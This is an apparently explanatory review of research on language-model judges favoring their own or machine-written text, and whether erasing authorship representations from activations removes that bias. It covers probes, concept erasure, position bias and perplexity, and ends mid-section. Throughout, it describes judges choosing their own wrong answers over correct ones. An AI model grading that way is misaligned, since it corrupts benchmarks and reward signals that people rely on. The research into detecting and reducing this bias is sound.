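# Whether erasing authorship from a model's representations removes its favoritism as an evaluator

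## The question and the ideas it rests on

In research on language models, a judge is a model that scores a text or chooses between texts. Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks, to supply reward signals during training, and to have a model revise its own drafts. Judges are a type of evaluator, a term for any model whose output ranks or scores text, including the search models that decide which passages answer a query. Many evaluators prefer machine-written text, and some judges prefer their own text. Favoritism is a preference for a text because of who or what wrote it, beyond what its quality warrants. One proposed remedy is to find where the model represents who wrote a text and delete that representation. This can work only if the favoritism depends on that representation.

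A language model acting as a judge shops for a client and reads two descriptions of the same product, such as a desk lamp. A person wrote one of them for an online shop, and a language model wrote the other from a bare list of the lamp's features. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment built on this choice, with a prompt that requires a decision even if the options are practically the same. The judge might pick the model's description, both for the lamp and for most other products. Some of the numbers the judge computes before it picks differ according to whether a person or a model wrote the text. A researcher can edit those numbers until the difference is gone, changing as little else as possible, and run the judge again to see whether its pick changes.

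### Inside a judge

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of usually several dozen layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation.

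Almost all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, so an activation at layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes this running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Information added by early layers persists, so an edit at a middle layer can target it. But later layers keep adding to the sum, and they can recompute authorship if the clues to it are still there.

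The position of an edit also matters. In the models that serve as judges, attention runs only backward, so an activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The judge's answer comes from the activation at the last position of the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains that when a prompt shows a text and then asks about it, anything the text contributes to the answer has to pass through the positions of the question and the answer cue. A researcher can therefore intervene at the words of the lamp description, at the question, or at the final position, and the three edits may have different effects. If the prompt contains two descriptions, the activations of the second can reflect the first, but not the reverse.

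An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Multiplying the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one number, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Researchers who study model internals often assume that concepts correspond to directions, so that this number is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They add that a direction that can push a model toward some behavior may be only one of several internal structures that affect it.

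The simplest way to get an authorship direction is to run many machine-written and human-written texts through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. A slightly more careful way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that is usually linear, on activations with known labels. A linear probe learns a direction *w* and an offset *b*, computes *w · h + b* for an activation *h*, and classifies the text as machine-written if the result is above zero.

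A probe that succeeds on new texts shows that the activations carry information about authorship, but not that the judge uses it. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also succeed by detecting something that accompanies authorship, such as sentence length. Laubrock describes this as the difference between what a model represents and how it reads the representation out into an answer. Erasing a concept means transforming activations so that probes of a chosen class can no longer detect it. This is one way to test the readout, because if the judge relied on the information, its verdicts should change once the information is gone.

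Such an experiment requires access to the model's activations. Researchers outside the companies that build the largest models have that access only when a model's weights are public, so most of the direct evidence concerns small open models, search models and detectors of machine-written text.

### Three things called authorship

"The judge knows who wrote the text" can mean at least three things, and researchers have looked for directions under each description.

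Own authorship means that the judge model itself wrote the text. It matters for self-preference, a judge's preference for its own text. Machine authorship means that some machine wrote the text, whether or not it was the judge, and it matters for a shared preference for machine text over human text. Stated authorship is what the prompt says about who wrote the text, whether or not it is true. For example, a line above the lamp description might name a language model as its author. If that line alone changes the judge's verdict, the change is a label effect.

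Stated authorship is the easiest to separate from the other two, because a researcher can vary it without changing the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, attach the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model" to the same item. A direction computed from that contrast reflects how the model processes a few words of the prompt, and may have little to do with the traces a model leaves in text it writes.

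Own and machine authorship are harder to pull apart, and a common experimental design mixes them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) contrasts a model's own news summaries with summaries by people, and treats success in telling them apart as self-recognition. But a text that the model wrote is also a text that a machine wrote. Subtraction of averages makes the mixture exact:

(own − human) = (own − other machine) + (other machine − human)

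The left side is the direction the experiment produces. The first term on the right is the difference between this model and other models, and the second is the difference between those other models and people. If the second term is much larger, a "self-recognition" direction is mostly a machine-authorship direction. Isolating the model's own authorship requires comparison texts from other models.

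A model's "own" text can mean any text from the same weights, or only text from those weights in their usual role. Text that a model writes when told to be a pirate is its own in the first sense but not the second. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, argues for the second, narrower reading. On this view, insofar as a chat model has a self, it is the Assistant, the helpful character that training after the initial text-prediction stage mainly shapes. A direction can also track whether a model claims to have written a text, which may differ from whether it did. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for the direction that corresponds to a model's choice to make that claim.

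So a direction found for one kind of authorship may not be the direction for another. Erasing the direction for "I wrote this" could leave a judge's general preference for machine-written text unchanged. Even if the direction for machine-written text were erased, the judge could still respond just as strongly to a line in the prompt stating who wrote the text.

### Three causal pictures

In the lamp example, something in the machine's description influenced the verdict. There are three explanations of how, and they predict different results from erasing authorship.

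The recognition picture holds that a text activates a concept of authorship in the judge, and that this concept affects the verdict. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, propose a version in which judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. Style still plays a part, since the judge has nothing else to recognize the author by. Panickssery and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies its own text by its wordiness. Wordiness then contributes to the preference by enabling recognition, so it isn't a rival explanation. The picture requires this influence to pass through the authorship concept, so erasing the concept should remove the favoritism and leave the rest of the judge's work unchanged. If labels act through the same concept, erasing it should remove their effect too.

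Panickssery and colleagues wrote in 2024 that confirming their hypothesis would take tools for studying model internals that did not yet exist. They also separated two forms of the hypothesis. The first is that a model that is better at recognizing its own text in general also favors its own text more. The second is that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognized that summary as its own. Erasure is relevant to the second form, since researchers remove the concept of authorship while the judge is reading a given text, then compare its verdicts with and without the erasure.

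The style picture has the same starting point but no intermediate step. Even rhythm, confident adjectives, clean punctuation, or predictability to a language model affect the verdict directly. The model may also form a representation of machine authorship from those features, and a probe may detect it with high accuracy, but the verdict does not depend on it. Laurito and colleagues designed their experiment to examine the effect of stylistic traces of authorship and left open whether the judge recognizes an author behind them. If the style picture is right, erasing the authorship concept will not change the favoritism.

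That prediction assumes that the edit removes the concept of authorship but leaves the style features intact. This is doubtful, because a probe detects authorship from whatever differs between the two groups of texts, including their use of confident adjectives. An edit thorough enough to prevent every probe from detecting authorship would also have to change the representation of style, at least the part that correlates with authorship. Favoritism might then fall even if the concept of authorship had never affected the verdict.

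The shared-direction picture is built on this overlap. Machine-written descriptions tend to be complete, well organized and free of typing errors. These traits are signs of machine authorship, features of style and, to some degree, merits. If the model represents authorship, style and quality along overlapping directions, editing one also changes the others. Suppose the verdict depends on how far an activation lies along a quality direction, and that direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the authorship direction (0 would mean that they are perpendicular, 1 that they coincide). A text that moves one unit along the authorship direction then gains 0.6 units of apparent quality without being any better, which is the favoritism. The simplest form of erasure subtracts from every activation its component along the authorship direction, which reduces that gain to zero. It also reduces the verdict's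 response to a step along the quality direction to 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent of what it was. The remaining response would be 19 percent with a cosine of 0.9 and 91 percent with a cosine of 0.3. On this picture, erasure reduces favoritism and sensitivity to quality together, and a larger overlap means a greater loss of sensitivity.

The overlap may come from the examples used to find the direction. If the machine texts among them were also the better texts, the difference of averages contains quality as well as authorship. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this kind of contamination by factors that occur together in the data. Better-matched pairs would remove it. The overlap may instead come from the model, which has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions and so cannot give each concept its own perpendicular direction. In that case,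 better examples would locate the authorship direction more precisely but would not make it more separable.

A judge's favoritism could come partly from recognizing its own writing and partly from favoring that writing's style, in which case erasing authorship would remove only some of the favoritism.

The outcomes are also harder to interpret than the predictions suggest. Unchanged verdicts fit the style picture, but Barez and colleagues point out that a model can hold the same information in several places, so the behavior can survive the loss of one copy. Reduced favoritism fits the recognition picture, but the edit may have damaged something else that the verdict needed. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) name the two checks such an experiment needs. Completeness is how fully the edit removes the target property, and selectivity is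 how well it leaves other properties unchanged. They measure both with separate probes, trained on data not used in the edit. For the lamp judge, one probe would look for remaining traces of authorship, and others would test whether properties like factual detail and readability can still be detected.

### What would count as success

Passing those checks says something about the activations. Success has to show in the verdicts, and it has three parts.

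The erasure must reduce favoritism, and measuring favoritism requires a standard for how often the judge should pick the machine's text, because preferring the better text is not a fault. Laurito and colleagues use the choices of people who don't know the author, and they count a model as biased only if it picks the machine's text more often than those people do. Suppose a judge picks the machine's description in 80 of 100 pairs and blind readers pick it in 55. The favoritism is then 25 points, and the edited judge should pick the machine's description 55 times; at 50, it would be biased against the machine's text. Human readers are an imperfect standard because, as Laurito and colleagues concede, a model might simply be better than a person at choosing products. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they leave out the matters of taste on which judges are often most useful.

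The edit must preserve the judge's correct verdicts. A judge that chooses at random shows no preference for mach-written text, so a fall in favoritism means little unless we also know how accuracy changed. The test needs pairs in which one text is clearly better, for instance because the other gets the lamp's dimensions wrong. The better text should be human-written in some pairs and machine-written in others. Pairs with the same kind of author are especially informative. If people wrote both descriptions, for example, authorship gives no reason to prefer either, so an edit that removed only authorship should not change the choice.

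Finally, the result must hold for text from models that were not used to find the direction. A direction computed from one model's prose may mostly capture that model's habits, such as frequent dashes or lists of three, and erasing it would then not reduce favoritism toward models with other habits. The straightforward test is to compute the direction from the output of some models and measure favoritism on the output of others. This matters in practice because new models keep appearing, and a judge in daily use will soon read text from models that did not exist when the direction was computed.

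## How much evaluators favor machine text

The size of a judge's favoritism depends on whether it compares machine text with human text or its own text with another model's. In one data set, where both can be measured from the same trials, the preference for machine text over human text is many times larger than any extra preference for the judge's own text.

### Machine text against human text

The lamp experiment is part of a larger study by Laurito and colleagues. The version published in 2025 used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description, abstract or plot summary. Five models wrote their own versions of these texts: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each product, the writing model received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For each paper,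 it received the full text without the abstract, along with a word limit, because the models' abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the originals. For each film, it received only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the plot in training.

The same five models also served as judges. Each compared all five models' texts with the human versions, in both orders, and chose a product to recommend, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, were given the same choices without knowing who had written what. Of the machine texts, they read only those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

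| Item | Writer of the machine text | People choosing it (%) | Models choosing it (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 | −1 |

On products, the judges' preference was the opposite of people's. On papers and films, people who didn't know which text was GPT-4's also leaned toward it, so most of the judges' raw preference matches theirs and only the remainder counts as favoritism. The judges showed no favoritism toward GPT-3.5's film summaries.

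The human baseline is weak because only six readers judged each kind of item, and they could say that they had no preference, while the prompt pressed the models to choose. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. A gap of 53 points would probably persist in a better sample, but gaps of 11 or 12 points might not.

The study also does not establish what the judges respond to. Laurito and colleagues suggest that part of the effect may come from social biases triggered by signs of the writer's class, nationality or gender, which human descriptions sometimes carry and model prose mostly lacks. If so, a direction computed from machine and human texts would partly encode the absence of these signs, and erasing it would reduce favoritism for a reason largely unrelated to machine authorship.

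### The judge's own text

The judges were also the writers, so the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five grid, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Each cell gives the share of trials in which that judge chose that writer's text over the human one. The diagonal cells show how often each judge chose its own text. A high diagonal value does not by itself show self-preference, since every judge, not just GPT-4, may favor GPT-4's descriptions.

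Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated these possibilities. The re-analysis rebuilds the three grids from 21,828 valid trials in the original study's public repository and fits a row-and-column model to them:

*share(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ · [i = j] + error*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a(i)* is the extra appeal of writer *i*'s text to all judges, and *b(j)* is judge *j*'s extra leaning toward machine text, whichever model wrote it. The bracket equals 1 on the diagonal, where a model judges its own text, and 0 elsewhere, so *γ* is the own-model premium. Suppose the average is 65 percent, GPT-4's text gains 10 points with every judge, and GPT-4 as a judge leans 5 points further toward machine text than the average judge. The cell for GPT-4 judging its own text would then be 80 percent without any premium, so only an excess over 80 is evidence of one.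 The best estimate of *γ* is the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty. The writer and judge effects cancel in this difference because each row and each column contains exactly one diagonal cell.

On products those averages are 78.8 and 77.5 percent, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium is −1.0 points on papers and 5.4 on films. Pooled over the three grids, it is 1.9 points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). To test it, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one (*p* = 0.14).

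In Żatuchin's simulations, the pooled test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so the null result is evidence against a premium that large. The data provide little evidence about premiums below roughly 4 points. The shared preference is much larger. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77 to 95 percent of trials, while people chose them in 36 percent.

A more common analysis treats each trial as independent evidence. This makes the pooled premium look highly significant (*z* = 3.9), which would have reversed the conclusion about self-preference. Żatuchin rejects it because the cells vary about four times as much as random sampling of trials would produce. For instance, three runs of one film cell with the same prompts gave 54, 66 and 70 percent. The number of models therefore limits what the data can show, and the study has only five, none newer than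 2024.

Żatuchin also declares a commercial interest. Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and its business depends partly on whether models share one taste or each prefer their own text. The counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation, and every rebuilt cell matches the published value.

The small premium may not carry over to other tasks. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a language model answered a question from two passages, one retrieved and one machine-written. Żatuchin fitted the same statistical model to that study's grid of four language models and found a premium of 14.8 points. A passage that a language model wrote itself also tends to repeat claims it would already make, so the 14.8 points mix preference for its own text with agreement with the content. For hiring, *AI Self-preferencing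 in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines whether models favor content that resembles their own output. Żatuchin summarizes its results as showing that self-preference varies from model to model and is strongest in a few leading ones.

The bias also seems to disappear in some tasks. *LLMs Are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a 2025 study by Chen, Jin and colleagues that Żatuchin cites, found that models preferred their own passages when the prompt concerned style but not when it concerned facts. A later section covers the separate preference for machine text that search models share.

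A judge may also favor text from related models, which is broader than favoring its own text but narrower than favoring any machine's text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this effect by using judges that never score their own outputs. Żatuchin reports its result as an increase of 3.4 to 8.4 points for text from the judge's own family, across four families of open models. The grids from Laurito and colleagues contain only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the estimated family effect for that pair is slightly negative. Family effects matter for erasure because a direction computed from one model's text may also capture features of text from related models.

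### Position bias

Many judges favor a text because of its position, either first or second. In experiments by Laurito and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first of two products 73 percent of the time. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58 percent and Llama 2's in 89 percent.

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. Averaging keeps position from helping either author, but it pulls every score toward 50 percent. If a judge decides a share *p* of pairs by position, and chooses the machine text in a share *m* of the rest, the measured preference is

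*0.5p + m(1 − p)*

Picking by position can hide a judge's preference for machine text. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a judge picks by position 80 percent of the time and otherwise chooses machine text 90 percent of the time, so its measured preference is only 58 percent. In the 27 runs where the repository records positions, Żatuchin found that real judges decided between 8 and 84 percent of items by position, with a median of 40 percent. Dropping those items moved a run's score by 14.5 points on average and by 42 at most.

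Position bias can also create the appearance of self-preference or hide it in a single cell. Llama 3.1 70B's choice depended on position for 72 percent of its own product descriptions, compared with 26 percent of the other writers' descriptions. Its raw score for its own text was therefore 19.5 points lower than its score for the others. Among items where its choice was the same in both orders, its own text scored 1.9 points higher. Across the four rows where this check was possible, removing the position-dependent items barely changed the average own-model contrast.

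The same distortion affects erasure experiments. A judge with *m* at 90 percent and *p* at 40 percent has a measured preference of 74 percent. If an edit to its activations makes it more erratic, raising *p* to 80 percent but leaving *m* unchanged, the measured preference falls to 58 percent. The judge still favors machine text as strongly as before whenever it responds to content, but the edit appears to have removed two thirds of the excess over 50 percent. A convincing experiment would report how often the verdict changes when the order of the texts is swapped, before and after the edit.

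### Recognition and familiarity

Two studies from 2024 set out the main explanations of self-preference, and they disagree about whether a concept of authorship is involved.

Panickssery and colleagues studied news summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and people, using a test of self-preference that needs no human ratings. If two models judge the same pair of summaries, one written by each, and neither favors itself, the probabilities they give their own summaries should add up to 1, but the sums were higher. The models could also sometimes recognize their own summaries, with GPT-4 reaching 73.5 percent accuracy against the other sources. After fine-tuning (further training) on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 percent accuracy.

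Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. The pattern also appeared when models were fine-tuned on one collection of news articles and tested on the other. As controls, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned other copies on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as comparing length, counting vowels or always answering "1". Those models fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that the fine-tuning procedure itself did not create the pattern. The result could also mean that something other than recognition affects both scores. Each score is the probability a model assigns to its own summary in a forced choice, and fine-tuning for recognition made the models more confident in such choices generally.

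The study also has evidence about individual summaries, which is closer to what an erasure experiment tests. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own correlated with its preference for that summary at 0.41 on one collection, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is consistent with recognition causing the preference, but smooth phrasing could raise both confidence and preference without either causing the other. All three models also told their own summaries apart most easily from human ones and preferred them most strongly over human ones, so part of the effect may be a response to machine text in general rather than to the model's own authorship.

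Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favor text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens,

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))*

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Typicality is a broader term for this predictability.

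Wataoka and colleagues compared eight judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people chose between two models' responses. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5 percent when they preferred the other model's. For the six open models, they grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of the six favored low-perplexity responses more than people did. In most of the models, this relation looked the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses.

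The evidence does not establish that familiarity fully explains self-preference, which would make the style picture right. The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary perplexities. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favored familiar text more than people did, but Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' own responses. They also did not change a text's perplexity while holding the rest of it fixed. Predictable text may be clearer or more conventional in format, and a judge could respond to those qualities instead.

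### When the judge's own text is better

A strong model may be right to prefer its own answers, in which case there is no bias for either explanation to account for. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. Eleven open models judged their own answers against those of seven other models.

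When exactly one of the two answers was correct, a judge's preference for its own answer counted as legitimate if that answer was the correct one. On the mathematics problems, 97 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were legitimate, as were 95 percent of those by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the other two tasks, the figures were between 81 and 89 percent. Yet Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics, and 73 percent of the time on factual questions, when its answer was wrong and the other model's was correct.

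These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 such pairs, and the judge chooses it in 88 of them. In the other 10 pairs its answer is wrong, but it still chooses that answer in 8. Because the judge is rarely wrong, 88 of its 96 self-preferring choices, or 92 percent, are legitimate, even though it chooses its own answer in 80 percent of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

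Even that second rate may overstate the bias. A model that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell which of two solutions is correct, so it might choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. Self-preference is how much more the judge favors its own losing answer against the reference than it favors the substitute against the same reference.

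Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the judge-task combinations still showed a statistically significant bias. For Qwen2.5-72B on factual questions, the rate of illegitimate self-preference was 62 percent before the control, and the excess over the substitute was 19 percentage points. A few other larger models also kept sizable effects. For Llama 3.1 8B on an instruction-following test, the corresponding figures were 39 percent and 7 points.

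The change was largest on the summarization task from Panickssery and colleagues. On one news collection, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a probability of about 49 percent, 18 points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries. The difference was 23 points on the other collection, and GPT-3.5 showed the same reversal. Each case included 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. These results weaken the claim that the original GPT models favored their own summaries on this task, but they do not refute the correlation in the fine-tuned models.

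Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by pairing answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale, and two answers formed a pair if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of twenty other models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers. Their measure of self-preference counts only choices that a judge repeats when the order of the answers changes, and subtracts a baseline calculated from pairs of other models' answers.

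Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored others' answers, and three were close to neutral. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own answer in 74 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own in 19 percent against a baseline of 42 percent. Strong biases in opposite directions could cancel out, leaving an average near zero.

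Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for position bias, but as defined it cannot fully remove a judge's general preferences in style, although they say it does. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it always equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will therefore still score as self-preferring. The equal scores also depend on two models' judgments, though human experts agreed with the resulting classification in about 80 percent of deliberately difficult cases.

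*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closest to testing recognition against familiarity while controlling for quality. Its judges answer yes-or-no questions about a single output, such as whether it avoids commas or passes a software test, and a program determines the correct answer. The researchers divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

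On a set of coding problems, most of the twelve judges had ratios above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but 97 percent of its verdicts were correct, so the denominator, its error rate on unrelated models' code, was probably tiny. On instruction-following, the ratios were mostly between 1 and 1.5, and only two clearly differed from 1. On subjective medical criteria, where a panel of models supplied the reference verdicts, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, while the two Llama judges were harder on their own outputs than on others'.

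For the nine open models, Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs into four groups by their perplexity for the judge. In the most predictable group, the judge's own outputs and those of other models were about equally familiar to it, yet the ratio was still 1.48 on the coding problems. On the medical criteria it was 1.03, or almost no bias. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain all of the bias, at least for code, although outputs within one group can still differ in perplexity.

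The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written a given output. On the coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it did not. Favoritism caused by recognition would produce this difference, but so could a judge being more willing both to claim and to pass code it believes is good. Separating these explanations would require changing the judge's representation of authorship while leaving the code unchanged.

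### Two targets for erasure

Erasing the representation of "I wrote this" would change little in the five models that Laurito and colleagues tested as judges. Their extra preference for their own model's text is about 2 points and probably no more than 4, so even a perfect edit would remove only about that much. Erasing the representation of "a machine wrote this" could have a much larger effect. The preference for GPT-4's product descriptions could fall by 53 points if the whole gap between the judges and people depends on that representation, but how much of the gap does is unknown.

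Detecting the smaller effect would require a different experiment. Żatuchin estimates that a five-model grid with 3,000 trials per cell would have an 85 percent chance of detecting a 5-point premium, as would an eight-model grid with 200 trials per cell. Researchers could also start with judges that have a large self-preference, such as LongCat-Flash-Chat, if they first rule out a shared preference for some feature of style.

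The difference in size also helps to interpret the effect of erasing a "self-recognition" direction that mixes a model's own authorship with machine authorship in general. If erasing it lowered the preference for machine descriptions by 30 points in judges like these five, losing the "I wrote this" information could explain only a few of those points.

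## What happens when the text or the author label is changed

Researchers can test the three causal pictures by changing what the judge reads. If they reword a text but keep its meaning, a change in the verdict suggests an effect of style, or of recognition that depends on style. If they change only the stated author, any change in the verdict is a label effect. Neither kind of experiment requires access to the judge's activations, so both work on closed models and cover newer and larger judges than the experiments on activations do.

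### Changing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to make a judge's own answer harder for it to recognize. Their five main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and gave a short reason for each choice. The models then judged pairs of these answers with the passage in view. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

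Harmful, or illegitimate, self-preference occurs when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. The three larger judges were the most accurate overall, but they lost the most accuracy when their own answer was wrong. In those cases, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own in a separate test (a correlation of 0.63).

The edit replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, chose the words and avoided any that appeared in the question. After the edit, the judges recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four additional judges:

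| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong (%) | Accuracy at recognizing its own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 |

If the edit works by disrupting recognition, the judges that lose the most recognition should improve the most, but these four don't show that pattern. Mistral Small improved by almost 7 points, twice as much as any other judge, although its recognition fell by only about 1 point and was very poor to begin with. Four judges are too few to be conclusive, but a smaller experiment on code shows a similar mismatch. In that experiment, another model restyled the judge's own faulty program without changing its output on the tests. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, its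 accuracy rose from 23 to 55 percent, while its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14 percent. Judging from the percentages, this comparison included only about 22 cases.

Replacing words with synonyms could also have made the answers worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had not written them, and those judges' preferences changed much less. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers, five annotators to each, before and after the edit and found no difference in quality.

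These checks make lower quality an unlikely explanation, but they don't distinguish self-recognition from a preference for familiar text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so replacing a word with a synonym tends to raise perplexity more for the author than for other models. A judge that favors predictable text would therefore also react most strongly to edits of its own answers, even if it had no concept of authorship.

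The edit also affected correct verdicts. Over all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was the correct one, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. It fell by 2.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, two of the three larger judges in the main group. This can happen when a judge's own answers are usually correct, as DeepSeek-V3's were in 66 percent of its pairs. If an edit made DeepSeek-V3 9 points less likely to choose its own answer, whether or not that answer was correct, it would gain about 3 points of accuracy from the pairs where its answer was wrong and lose about 6 from the others. An erasure that made a strong judge less likely to choose its own answers, right or wrong, would lower its accuracy in the same way.

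### Making both answers sound alike

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges then recognized their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng had expected the opposite, since removing the difference in style altogether should help more than a two-word change does.

Their explanation is that once the stylistic cues are gone, the judge relies on shared belief. It still holds the belief that led to its answer, so it favors the answer it agrees with, and it can use the same agreement to identify which answer it wrote. Erasing a representation of authorship would not remove this kind of self-preference, because the judge would still believe its answer was correct.

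Shared belief explains why self-preference survived the paraphrasing, but not why it grew. Before the paraphrase, both style and belief favored the judge's own answer. Afterward only belief did, so the preference should have weakened or stayed the same. The judge may have weakened the competitor's argument while paraphrasing it, since it was restating a case for a conclusion it had rejected. The human check on quality doesn't rule this out, because it covered the synonym changes and not the full paraphrase, which changes far more. Alternatively, the disagreement between two answers may be easier to notice when they share a style.

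A further experiment tested whether a judge's own wording could outweigh its original answer. The judge saw the competitor's correct option with an explanation the judge had written, next to its own wrong option with the competitor's explanation. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, so their own wording could outweigh their original answer, while the two weaker judges became less likely to choose it. Stronger models may write better explanations, which alone would produce the same result. When the researchers limited the comparison to the three stronger models, whose explanations were closer in quality, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

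Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, also removed differences in style, but here self-preference fell. They had DeepSeek-V3, which had written neither answer in a pair, rewrite both in an "attractive" or "humorous" style. They measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which a panel of other models chose that answer. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

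| Judge | Style of the rewrite | Self-preference before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before chat training | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
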